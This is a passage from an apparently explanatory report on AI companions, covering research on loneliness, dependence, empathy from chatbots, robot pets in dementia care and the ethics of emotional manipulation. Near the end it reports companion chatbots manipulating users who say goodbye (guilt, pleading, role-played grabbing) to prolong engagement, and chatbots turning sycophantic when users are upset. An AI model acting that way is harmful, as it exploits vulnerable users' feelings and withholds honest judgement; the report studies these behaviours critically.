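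Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary users, using software to label the emotional content of over 3 million conversations so that no person had to read them. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, defined as anyone among the top 1,000 users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed, though only a minority in either group called it a friend.

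The survey has obvious weaknesses, since it was an optional pop-up on the website and OpenAI had first released the voice mode on phones. But the concentration of emotional use in a few people affects how to interpret every trial described here. If one user in a hundred became lonelier by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations. None of these trials could detect a change that small, but among tens of millions of users it would mean hundreds of thousands of lonelier people.

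### Two experiments with better results

At least one trial has found that a chatbot reduced loneliness. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without it, and felt more connected to their university. This is probably the 2026 trial of Flourish, the well-being app with the chatbot Sunnie.

Some of the activities that Sunnie suggests involve other people, so the students may have become less lonely because of Sunnie's company or because it prompted them to spend time with others. Comparing Sunnie with no app cannot separate these explanations, or rule out the effect of being given something that is supposed to help. The trials of Sam and Replika were stricter tests because their other groups also had a daily task.

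The other experiment fits the idea that a chatbot can help by leading people back to each other, though it did not measure loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC trial, and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something unrelated. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn reports that those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The chatbot's excessive positivity didn't seem to spoil the conversation for them, even when the other person reacted differently.

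### Why lonely users are hard to learn from

No trial has assigned people to an AI companion for a year, so evidence about longer periods comes from surveys. In analyzing them, researchers have to account for people who are already lonely being more likely to seek out a companion.

A survey can find that companion users are lonelier than non-users even when the companion reduces loneliness, if lonely people are more likely to use one. For example, 40 of 100 lonely people might use a companion, but only 10 of 100 people who are not lonely. If the companion has no effect, 40 of the 50 users (80 per cent) are lonely, compared with 60 of the 150 non-users (40 per cent). If the companion instead cures ten of its users of their loneliness, 30 of the 50 users (60 per cent) are still lonely, which remains higher than the 40 per cent among non-users.

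Surveying the same people several times partly solves this problem. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start and see whether those who use companions more become lonelier later. However, they cannot easily adjust for events between surveys. For example, a divorce could lead someone both to start talking to a chatbot in March and to feel lonelier in July.

Random assignment solves that problem, but researchers can only assign a kind of use that volunteers will accept. Guingrich and Graziano's participants had not sought out a companion and used Replika for about ten minutes a day. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who already talked to AI for social purposes and did so for an average of 5.5 hours a week, or about 47 minutes a day. A trial that finds brief daily use has little effect on the average volunteer can still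 miss effects on people who choose to use a companion much more.

### A year of surveys

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Their two measures of loneliness gave different results.

One measure was a single question about emotional isolation. People who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. The other was a broader measure of social connection, which changes more slowly. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

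Both measures therefore support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only one supports the idea that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn thinks a few months of chatbot use might affect how isolated people feel without changing how connected they consider themselves. That may be right, but the pattern could also have appeared by chance in one of several analyses, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because the work was exploratory. Folk told 404 Media that he would not call the pattern a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could be driving both their loneliness and their chatbot use.

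Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Each time they asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. The main outcome was well-being, which included loneliness, belonging and satisfaction with life.

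How much people used Character.AI at the start had no direct association with their well-being a year later, but it had an indirect one. People who used it more at the start tended to use it more at follow-up, and those who used it more at follow-up had lower well-being. This indirect association was tiny, as a person whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would have well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Each of the three estimates only just reached statistical significance.

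Another problem is that 743 people never answered the second survey. Many had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and could not be contacted. Users who had been happier or had used the chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, but it relies on assumptions about the missing people.

### Do companions take time away from people?

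A companion could make someone lonelier if time with it replaces time with people, which is called social displacement. In a survey of teenagers that De Freitas cites, a third had at some point chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation, which gives some reason to worry.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that displacement mostly explains the lower well-being of heavy users. Their argument has two steps. At follow-up, people whose use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.15 higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through time with people:

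−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.03

The researchers calculated a figure of −0.02 from unrounded numbers. After they accounted for time spent with people, the remaining link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant.

The calculation is sound, but it does not show that chatbots replaced time with people. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, so they don't know whether it had fallen. A man who moves to a town where he knows nobody might see few people, feel low and spend his evenings on Character.AI. He would fit the pattern even though the chatbot filled only time he was already spending alone.

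People were also talking to each other less before AI companions became popular. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, analysed recordings from more than 2,000 people and found that the number of words they spoke per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, or 28 per cent in total. Pfeifer suspects the cause is technology in general, such as text messages replacing phone calls, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily mistake a trend like this for the effect of a chatbot.

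Better evidence would come from measuring people's social lives before and after they start using a companion, and comparing them with similar people who don't use one. Guingrich and Graziano's trial did this over three weeks and found no harm to people's relationships. It is the best evidence so far against the idea that companions displace human contact, but the trial was short, and using the companion for ten minutes a day left participants plenty of time for friends.

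### Missing a chatbot

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort and being distressed when it is unavailable. Companies create natural tests of this when they change their products. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and signs of poor mental health. According to De Freitas, some wrote as if they had lost the companion. The reaction was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In both cases, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version in their posts.

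Regular users can become strongly attached to AI companions. In surveys, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology, though less than that of a pet. De Freitas argues that companions invite unusually strong attachment because they respond, seem to understand, rarely judge and are always there. Some companions also use emotional appeals to stop people leaving, but that is a separate issue from whether their company helps users.

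Grief at losing something doesn't prove that depending on it was bad. People grieve for dogs, and few would conclude that they should never have had one. In a five-week study that Guingrich and Graziano summarise, researchers distinguished attachment from dependence. They encouraged 89 of the 149 participants to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. These participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and reported that they increasingly liked spending time with other people.

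Many users also stop without apparent difficulty. A quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached a second time had stopped using it. The risk of dependence seems concentrated among the heaviest chatbot users, but researchers don't yet know whether heavy use causes dependence or results from it.

### People with few others to talk to

The people who could benefit most from an AI companion may also be the most vulnerable to harm from one. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This finding doesn't show that companions caused the harm the headline suggests, since someone with few friends may confide in a chatbot because life is already going badly.

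Sahandi and Banks divided their 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. The closer the bond, the more people felt that the AI gave them care and belonging. But the groups differed only slightly in how lonely they were. A close bond with an AI may meet a need without relieving the wider lack of human contact. Or the most attached users may have been lonelier to begin with, and the AI may have brought them down to about the same level as everyone else. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

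People who are prone to attachment probably respond to companions more strongly. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, but those who were lonelier at the start were not. Loneliness is different from wanting company, and someone who has been lonely for years may have stopped seeking others out. Guingrich and Graziano also cite work in which anxiety about close relationships was a better predictor than loneliness of how humanlike people found objects and machines. De Freitas adds that people form attachments to things more readily when the people close to them are unreliable.

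AI companions don't necessarily harm vulnerable people. Guingrich and Graziano found that 31 Replika users with signs of vulnerability, such as low self-esteem, loneliness and mental health problems, reported no greater effect on their relationships than the other 47 users. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference. Companions may also have serious benefits. In one survey, 3 per cent of Replika users said that it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, but even a small chance of preventing a death matters a lot when weighed against the slight differences in well-being that the year-long surveys found.

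Most of this research involved students or people who do paid surveys online. First-year students are often lonely, but they live among thousands of potential friends, so they have a better alternative to a chatbot. Dunn suggests that companions could be more valuable to isolated older people, whose realistic alternative may be television. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and there is nothing else. It is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. A useful trial would have to recruit such people and follow them for months, giving one group a companion and another regular calls from a person. In a four-week programme that De Freitas and colleagues cite, trained callers rang people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell.

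## Does it matter that the machine does not mean it?

A friend who says "You handled that well" usually believes it, which is partly why the words are comforting. A chatbot can write the same sentence without any such belief behind it. Knowing this may make its praise or sympathy less comforting, and experiments can measure how much less. It is harder to say whether comfort from a chatbot is bad in some way even when it works.

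### The same message with a different author

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation in their lives and got a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers did not always tell them truthfully which had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. The two effects seem to have cancelled out, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when they were told the truth about who had replied.

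Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people shared emotional experiences and received replies. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it, which isolated the effect of the label. Those who thought a person had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who were told it came from an AI. The more they suspected that the person had used AI, the less empathic they found the reply.

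According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made little difference to replies that mainly showed understanding, but mattered more for those that expressed shared feeling or concern. This makes sense because readers can judge understanding from the words but have to take concern on trust. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) found the same pattern with a newer model.

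Even partial AI involvement can put people off. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice from a human working with AI as no more empathic than advice from AI alone.

The main evidence against a general penalty comes from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). Participants rated relationship advice written by GPT-4 or by people, with labels that named the author correctly or incorrectly. The table shows how much lower people rated empathy when they thought an AI was the author. For this study, the table includes only emotional empathy, the impression that the author shares the reader's feelings.

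| Experiment | People | Drop in rated empathy (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | 0.34 |
| Zhao's replication | 272 | 0.47 |
| Medical advice | 700 | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 486 | About 0.1, not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | 0.21 |

Festor and colleagues conclude that the wording of advice matters more than beliefs about who wrote it. That may be right, but their first experiment is weak evidence that beliefs don't matter. Nearly a third of the original participants could not recall what the researchers had told them about the author. Among those who could, average ratings were lower on every measure when the advice was labelled as AI-written. The participants were also judging advice written for somebody else. People probably care more about whether the author means it when the advice is about their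 own life.

### A listener that cannot judge

A machine that cannot care about a person also cannot think badly of them. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 people to imagine arriving late for work at a bookshop. Participants heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, wrote about it to a coworker or an AI, and then heard the same supportive message. Those who thought the message came from an AI were less anxious (d = 0.57) and less stressed (d = 0.37) than those who thought it came from a coworker. They also worried less about what the listener thought of them, which seems to explain part of the difference.

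A second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline. For anxiety, the AI's advantage over the two human listeners combined was smaller, at 0.30, and the stranger did no better than the coworker. Both experiments date from 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, but a third experiment found a similar benefit in real conversations.

This appears to contradict Rubin and colleagues, whose participants felt better when they thought a human had replied. The results may differ because people needed different things. Someone who has just been told off may mostly want not to be judged again, while someone sharing a loss or a success may want company.

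The answer also depends on whom people want to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to choose between an AI and a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen the AI. In an automated analysis of the transcripts, the chatbot was no more empathic towards those people, so their preference seems to have changed how they experienced similar words.

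Most participants in that research chose the AI. But in three experiments by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 2026), people chose a human's reply 57 to 62 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation with a stranger makes people more afraid of being judged than a single written reply does.

Participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments preferred humans even though they rated the AI's replies higher. One explanation, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes, is that people value human empathy because giving it takes time and energy. Yet the participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have judged effort by a reply's detail, which is a poor guide to a machine's effort.

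Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait for a human to read about their experience even if the human would not reply. They seem to have wanted another person to know what had happened to them, which no chatbot can provide. Better wording cannot explain their choice, because they would not receive a reply.

Knowing that a machine has no feelings makes its sympathy somewhat less effective for many people, and more effective for some. These findings mostly come from reactions to a single message or a short chat, and the reactions may change with use. Shi and colleagues analysed the four-week ChatGPT trial and found that daily personal conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI.

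### A compliment without an opinion

Even if sincerity made no difference to how people feel, many would still think there was something wrong with a mirror that says "You look elegant." Their objection can take the form of an argument:

1. A compliment normally reports an appraisal. The speaker has noticed something about the hearer and thinks well of it.
2. The mirror has no opinion of anyone.
3. Its compliment therefore reports an appraisal that nobody has made.
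4. It is bad for people to take pleasure in such a report.
5. The mirror's compliment is therefore bad for the people it pleases.

The second premise is true of the mirror in Augsburg, which chose its remarks by fixed rules, but it is less clearly true of every machine. Praise for a specific quality mainly needs to be accurate. If a piano program has measured the tempo, its message "You held the tempo" is correct whether or not the program feels anything. Praise that expresses admiration or affection, such as "I'm proud of you", needs someone who has that feeling, and no measurement of the pupil's playing can make it true.

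The mirror's designers may have meant the compliments they wrote, but they had never seen most of the people who received them. A birthday card also contains a stranger's words, but the sender chooses it for a particular person. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, similarly traces chatbots' empathy to people, calling it "a synthesis of human empathy". Many of the people whose writing trained the chatbots meant what they wrote, though they were writing about someone other than the user.

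The fourth premise is the weakest. Someone who knows that the mirror has no opinion is not misled into thinking they have impressed it. People enjoy hearing a waiter say "Excellent choice" without believing that the waiter has carefully considered their order.

Sincerity may matter more when someone is seriously ill. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes the view that patients get the medical benefits of empathy only if they sense that a carer has real feelings about their joy and suffering. On this view, it is not enough for a machine to label a patient's fear correctly. If so, insincere comfort would also work less well, at least for patients who know it is insincere.

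### Feeling valued and being valued

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Once inside, they would believe it was all real. Nozick thought people would have good reasons not to plug in for life. Applied to praise, the argument goes like this:

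1. If only feelings mattered, people would have no good reason to refuse a machine that guaranteed better ones.
2. People do have good reason to refuse. They want to have friends, for example, and not only to feel as though they do.
3. Something besides feelings therefore matters, and being valued by others is a plausible example.
4. Automatic praise can make a person feel valued when nobody values them.
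5. Automatic praise therefore leaves out something that matters.

One reply is that people refuse because they prefer the life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent did. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more of the students should have chosen to leave.

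These figures are rough because only about two dozen students answered each version. They also give Nozick some support, since just over half of the students would have given up everything familiar for a reality they knew nothing about. Status quo bias probably explains part of the reluctance to plug in, but not all of it.

A better reply is that enjoying a few pleasant moments differs from living a life of illusion. Someone who plugs in for good gives up their friends, their work and any chance of finding out the truth, while someone who enjoys a compliment from a mirror at breakfast keeps all of these. The argument gives a good reason to think that the mirror's compliment is worth less than a friend's, but it can still be worth having. It becomes harmful if it replaces being valued by people, or if the person can no longer tell the two apart.

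### Sparrow's objection to robot pets

The philosopher Robert Sparrow went further in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), written when companies were starting to promote robot pets as company for older people. His argument is roughly this:

1. A robot pet does not care about its owner.
2. Owners benefit significantly only if they delude themselves about this.
3. People have a duty, though a weak one, to see the world as it is.
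4. Owners who give in to the delusion therefore fail in that duty.
5. It is wrong to design and sell robot pets in so far as doing so relies on or encourages the delusion.

Sparrow's objection applies even if no one feels worse. In his view, an owner who was happy with a robot dog for the rest of their life would still have got something wrong.

Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, compares such devices to stage magic, in which the magician and the audience create the illusion together. People who gasp when a magician saws an assistant in half still know it is a trick. Russell Blackford replied to Sparrow in 2012 that people can engage in some make-believe about a robot, much as they do with fiction, and still know what is real.

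The evidence largely supports the critics, at least for adults who understand what the device is. Fogg and Nass found that flattery can cheer people up even when they know it is empty. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants felt chatbots understood and helped them but did not believe the chatbots cared. Sparrow could answer that a robot dog offers affection rather than advice, and that affection is harder to enjoy without believing in it.

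PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment that gives him a little support. Participants talked to two chatbots, one of which the researchers introduced as a person. Most suspected that both were chatbots, yet they found the supposed person more comforting and told it more. People can therefore suspect that something is a machine and still be influenced by being told it is a person. But if that is a delusion, so is crying at a film, and it is hard to believe that anyone has a duty not to cry at films.

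### A seal that some people take for real

Many care homes use Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal, with people who have dementia. Some of these people know it is a robot, some think it is an animal, and others may know one day and not the next. Coeckelbergh's comparison with stage magic doesn't work for people who don't realise Paro is a robot, because the audience at a magic show knows it is watching a trick.

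The largest trial of Paro, published by Wendy Moyle and colleagues in 2017, followed 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes for ten weeks. Some homes gave residents Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, others gave them the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest provided usual care. In videos, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. But the people rating the videos could see who had a seal, and scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

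With the working seal, residents looked at it more and talked more during the sessions than with the switched-off one, but it had no clear advantage for mood or agitation. Much of the emotional benefit may therefore come from holding something soft, or from the attention that comes with it, rather than from the seal's apparent responses.

In a smaller Norwegian trial by Nina Jøranson and colleagues, published in 2015, 60 people with dementia either met in groups with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks or received their usual care. Three months after the sessions ended, agitation and depression had improved in the Paro group compared with the usual-care group. But the usual-care group had no extra group activity, so the company of other people may have helped more than the robot.

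Some robots in dementia care also give praise. Rouaix, Retru-Chavastel and colleagues (2017) tested robot-assisted therapy with nine hospital patients whose average age was 86. NAO, a small humanoid robot, demonstrated exercises alongside a therapist and said things such as "You're doing great." Patients showed more positive emotion in these sessions than in one with the therapist alone, though the novelty of a talking robot may have contributed. An operator pressed buttons to make the robot speak, so the praise may have reflected a real person's opinion. Patients could therefore have been right to feel that someone thought they were doing well, even if they were mistaken about who it was.

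### Is the comfort worth the misunderstanding?

The duty Sparrow describes, to see the world as it is, doesn't apply well to someone with advanced dementia, because people cannot have a duty to do what they are unable to do. The responsibility falls instead on the staff who hand over the robot seal and the company that makes it.

Whether they are right to offer it depends partly on the alternative. Care homes sometimes treat severe agitation with antipsychotic drugs, which raise the risk of stroke and death in people with dementia. Rouaix and colleagues cite a study in which people who used Paro needed fewer psychoactive and painkilling drugs. If Paro can spare someone a dangerous drug, the false belief that it is alive seems a minor harm by comparison. The case for Paro is weaker if the alternative is a visitor, or a soft toy that lifts mood about as well and imitates a live animal less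 closely.

It also depends on what staff say. They can give someone the seal without claiming that it is alive, and answer honestly if the person asks. They don't have to correct a resident every time she calls it a good boy, since the correction could upset her and she may soon forget it. In interviews by Anna Day and colleagues in 2011, people with dementia generally found lies acceptable if these were in the person's best interests. The study was small, but the people interviewed have more at stake than philosophers do.

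A person's earlier values could count against giving them a robot seal when they have dementia. A retired scientist who hated pretence all her life might have been appalled to think that she would cuddle a robot and ask whether it was hungry. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people have an interest in their whole life going as they think it should, and that this interest survives dementia. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should give priority to the person in front of them, who may no longer hold those values. Dresser's view seems more convincing for something as minor as a toy seal, especially if the person is frightened without it. Relatives who know that the person would have hated it still have a reason to try music first.

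### A daily compliment

The disagreement about sincerity is partly a disagreement about what makes a life go well. Suppose a retired man has a mirror that plays the message "Looking sharp today" every morning. He knows that a timer triggers it and that it would be the same for anyone. He laughs anyway and leaves for the shops in a better mood.

Hedonist, desire-based and objective-list accounts of well-being all allow that this is good for him. He enjoys it, which is enough for a hedonist. He presumably wants to start the day cheerfully, so he gets something he wants. Most objective lists include pleasure, and he has no false belief that could count against it. He doesn't gain friendship, knowledge or achievement, but he doesn't lose any either. The accounts part only when the case changes:

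| Change | Hedonist account | Desire-based account | Objective-list account |
|---|---|---|---|
| He comes to believe that the mirror admires him | Better, if he enjoys it more | No better, if what he wants is to be admired | Worse in one way, because he misunderstands his situation |
| He is so content with the mirror that he stops seeing friends | No worse, if he is just as happy | Depends on whether he would want his friends back if he understood what he had given up | Worse, because he has lost friendships |

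In the original case, the compliment can also harm him even if he believes nothing false. Suppose it still cheers him up, but he is embarrassed to need it and wishes he didn't. A hedonist would subtract the embarrassment from the pleasure and might still find a small gain. On a desire-based account, the mirror may be bad for him overall, even though it gives him a pleasant morning, because it makes him someone he doesn't want to be.

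## When does shaping someone's feelings become manipulation?

A mirror that says "Looking sharp today" affects how its owner feels, as does a sunny kitchen. Designers can't avoid influencing people's moods a little, because every object's colour, shape or sound does so. A company that sells complimenting mirrors could therefore argue that it only does openly what all designers do.

Some influence on feelings is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. Defenders of nudges also argue that influence is unavoidable. A nudge is a deliberate change to how a choice is presented, meant to steer people towards the better option. A canteen manager has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a good reply. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each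 other, but a man on his way to a job interview still does wrong if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

The objection does defeat the simplest complaint, that a device is manipulative because its makers want it to affect feelings. People dress up for a first date to affect how the other person feels, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. Critics of affective technology need to explain how the bad cases differ from the date.

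### Hidden, irrational or indifferent

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers an influential definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes options. People who discover the manipulation feel "played".

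The weaknesses can be emotional. In a longer paper, *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document from 2017 about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used such detection to target advertisements. A company that used it to sell make-up to a girl when she felt ugly would meet every part of their definition.

But some manipulation is obvious to its victim. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows the example of a father whose daughter has booked a trip to New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide an influence, but the father seems to hide nothing, and he gets what he wants. Klenk also objects that, on their account, manipulation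 stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Whether the father manipulates his daughter should depend on what he does rather than on whether she notices.

A second answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers little more than subliminal messages, if they worked, but a looser reading covers any influence that isn't an argument, including dressing up for a first date and graphic warnings about smoking. The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a more promising version, in which a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Calming someone could then be manipulative if they have good reason to be angry, but would not be if they are panicking over nothing.

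Klenk's own answer is that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. A person acts manipulatively, on this view, when two things are true:

1. They aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
2. They don't care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this "carelessness" but, *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, changed the word to "indifference" because many manipulators plan with great care. The definition suits affective technology because it covers feelings directly, whereas Susser and colleagues focus on decisions, and a compliment may not lead to one. It is also so broad that parents manipulate small children all the time by this standard, and Klenk suspects that they are often right to do so.

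### A compliment, a reflection, a pulse and a chatbot

The accounts give different answers about devices that the report has already described:

| Device | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reason? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror that openly pays compliments | No | Only in the loose sense | Yes, if everyone gets the same words |
| Fitting-room mirror that secretly adds a smile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
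| False heartbeat that the wearer has chosen | No | Yes, in the loose sense | Yes |
| Chatbot tuned to please | Often, though perhaps not on purpose | Partly, since it also gives arguments | Usually |

The clearest case is a shop mirror that secretly adds a smile to a customer's reflection. A customer who sees herself looking happy in a scarf may take this as evidence that she likes the scarf, when the software produced the smile. The one small experiment on scarves could not establish that the trick works. If it doesn't, Susser and colleagues would call the mirror a failed attempt at manipulation, but Klenk could still say that the shop had acted manipulatively. The same software is much less concerning when someone installs it in their own bedroom for fun.

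An open compliment isn't hidden influence, but if the mirror tells every visitor "You look elegant," it gives none of them a reason to feel elegant. "Your blonde hair is wonderful" at least refers to something real about the visitor. Even the generic compliment may be harmless. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen considers it manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities in order to make a conversation easier, but he argues that this kind of manipulation is so socially useful that it can't be bad in itself.

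The false heartbeat shows why a "yes" in the table doesn't settle whether a device wrongs its wearer. A slow vibration gives the wearer no reason to be calm before a speech, but neither does camomile tea. If the wearer knows what the device does and puts it on for that purpose, it is hard to say who has wronged them. The experiment in which participants believed the device measured blood pressure was different, because they had not chosen to be calmed.

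The chatbot is the hardest case because it may flatter users without anyone having intended it to. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to judge an influence that no identifiable human intention explains. Klenk's proposal, in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, is to ask what the system optimises for. If training rewards replies that users like, whether or not they are right, flattery is a predictable result rather than an accident, even if nobody intended it, and a company that knows this and carries on is at least indifferent.

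*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that chatbots agree with users more when messages include emotional context. This is troubling because upset people may most need a second opinion. The paper raises the concern that systems adjust "strategically" to keep people engaged. But upset people probably reward sympathy, so training on human approval could produce the same pattern without any plan by the chatbot.

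### Who gains when the user comes back?

Suppose a companion app costs £10 a month. A lonely man uses it for two months, joins a choir, and cancels, so the company earns £20. If he never joins the choir and keeps the app for two years, the company earns £240. The company may want him to be happy, but it makes twelve times as much if he goes on needing the product.

This conflict of interest does not prove wrongdoing. Physiotherapists who charge by the session have it too, but professional rules limit what physiotherapists can do, and their patients can tell whether a knee has stopped hurting. Users of a comforting app have weaker evidence of whether it helps, because it can make them feel better each evening without improving their well-being over the month.

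How a company is paid also affects its incentive to keep people using its product. With advertising, it earns more for every extra minute of use. With a flat subscription, extra messages add to the company's computing bill, but a frequent user is presumably more likely to renew. A company could also charge for a fixed course, as a driving school does, and lose no income when the customer stops needing the product.

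### What happens when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines a moment when the two interests clearly diverge. Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a person. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent included a farewell, and the share rose to more than half in some of the longest. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can respond before they do.

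The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the user in 200 conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a message like "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
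| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4 per cent, which excludes the 200 farewells from Flourish. The paper's summary describes 1,200 "real farewells", which is misleading because an AI wrote the user's side and the total includes those 200. In the most common tactic, the chatbot implied that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it suggested that it would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something interesting. Some chatbots role-played physically stopping the user.

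De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish, the well-being app, as a sign that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves. This is plausible, although one app is weak evidence. The researchers also talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and many of the characters on Character.ai are created by users. A clingy reply there might come from a character that someone wrote as a jealous boyfriend. The researchers leave open whether such replies come from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned, but the company profits from the extra time users spend chatting in any case.

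One experiment measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply differed slightly from the one in the first experiment.

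| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

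The headline finding is that manipulative replies increased engagement "up to 14×". That is roughly right for the number of messages, but only because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The most effective reply kept people talking for about 80 extra seconds.

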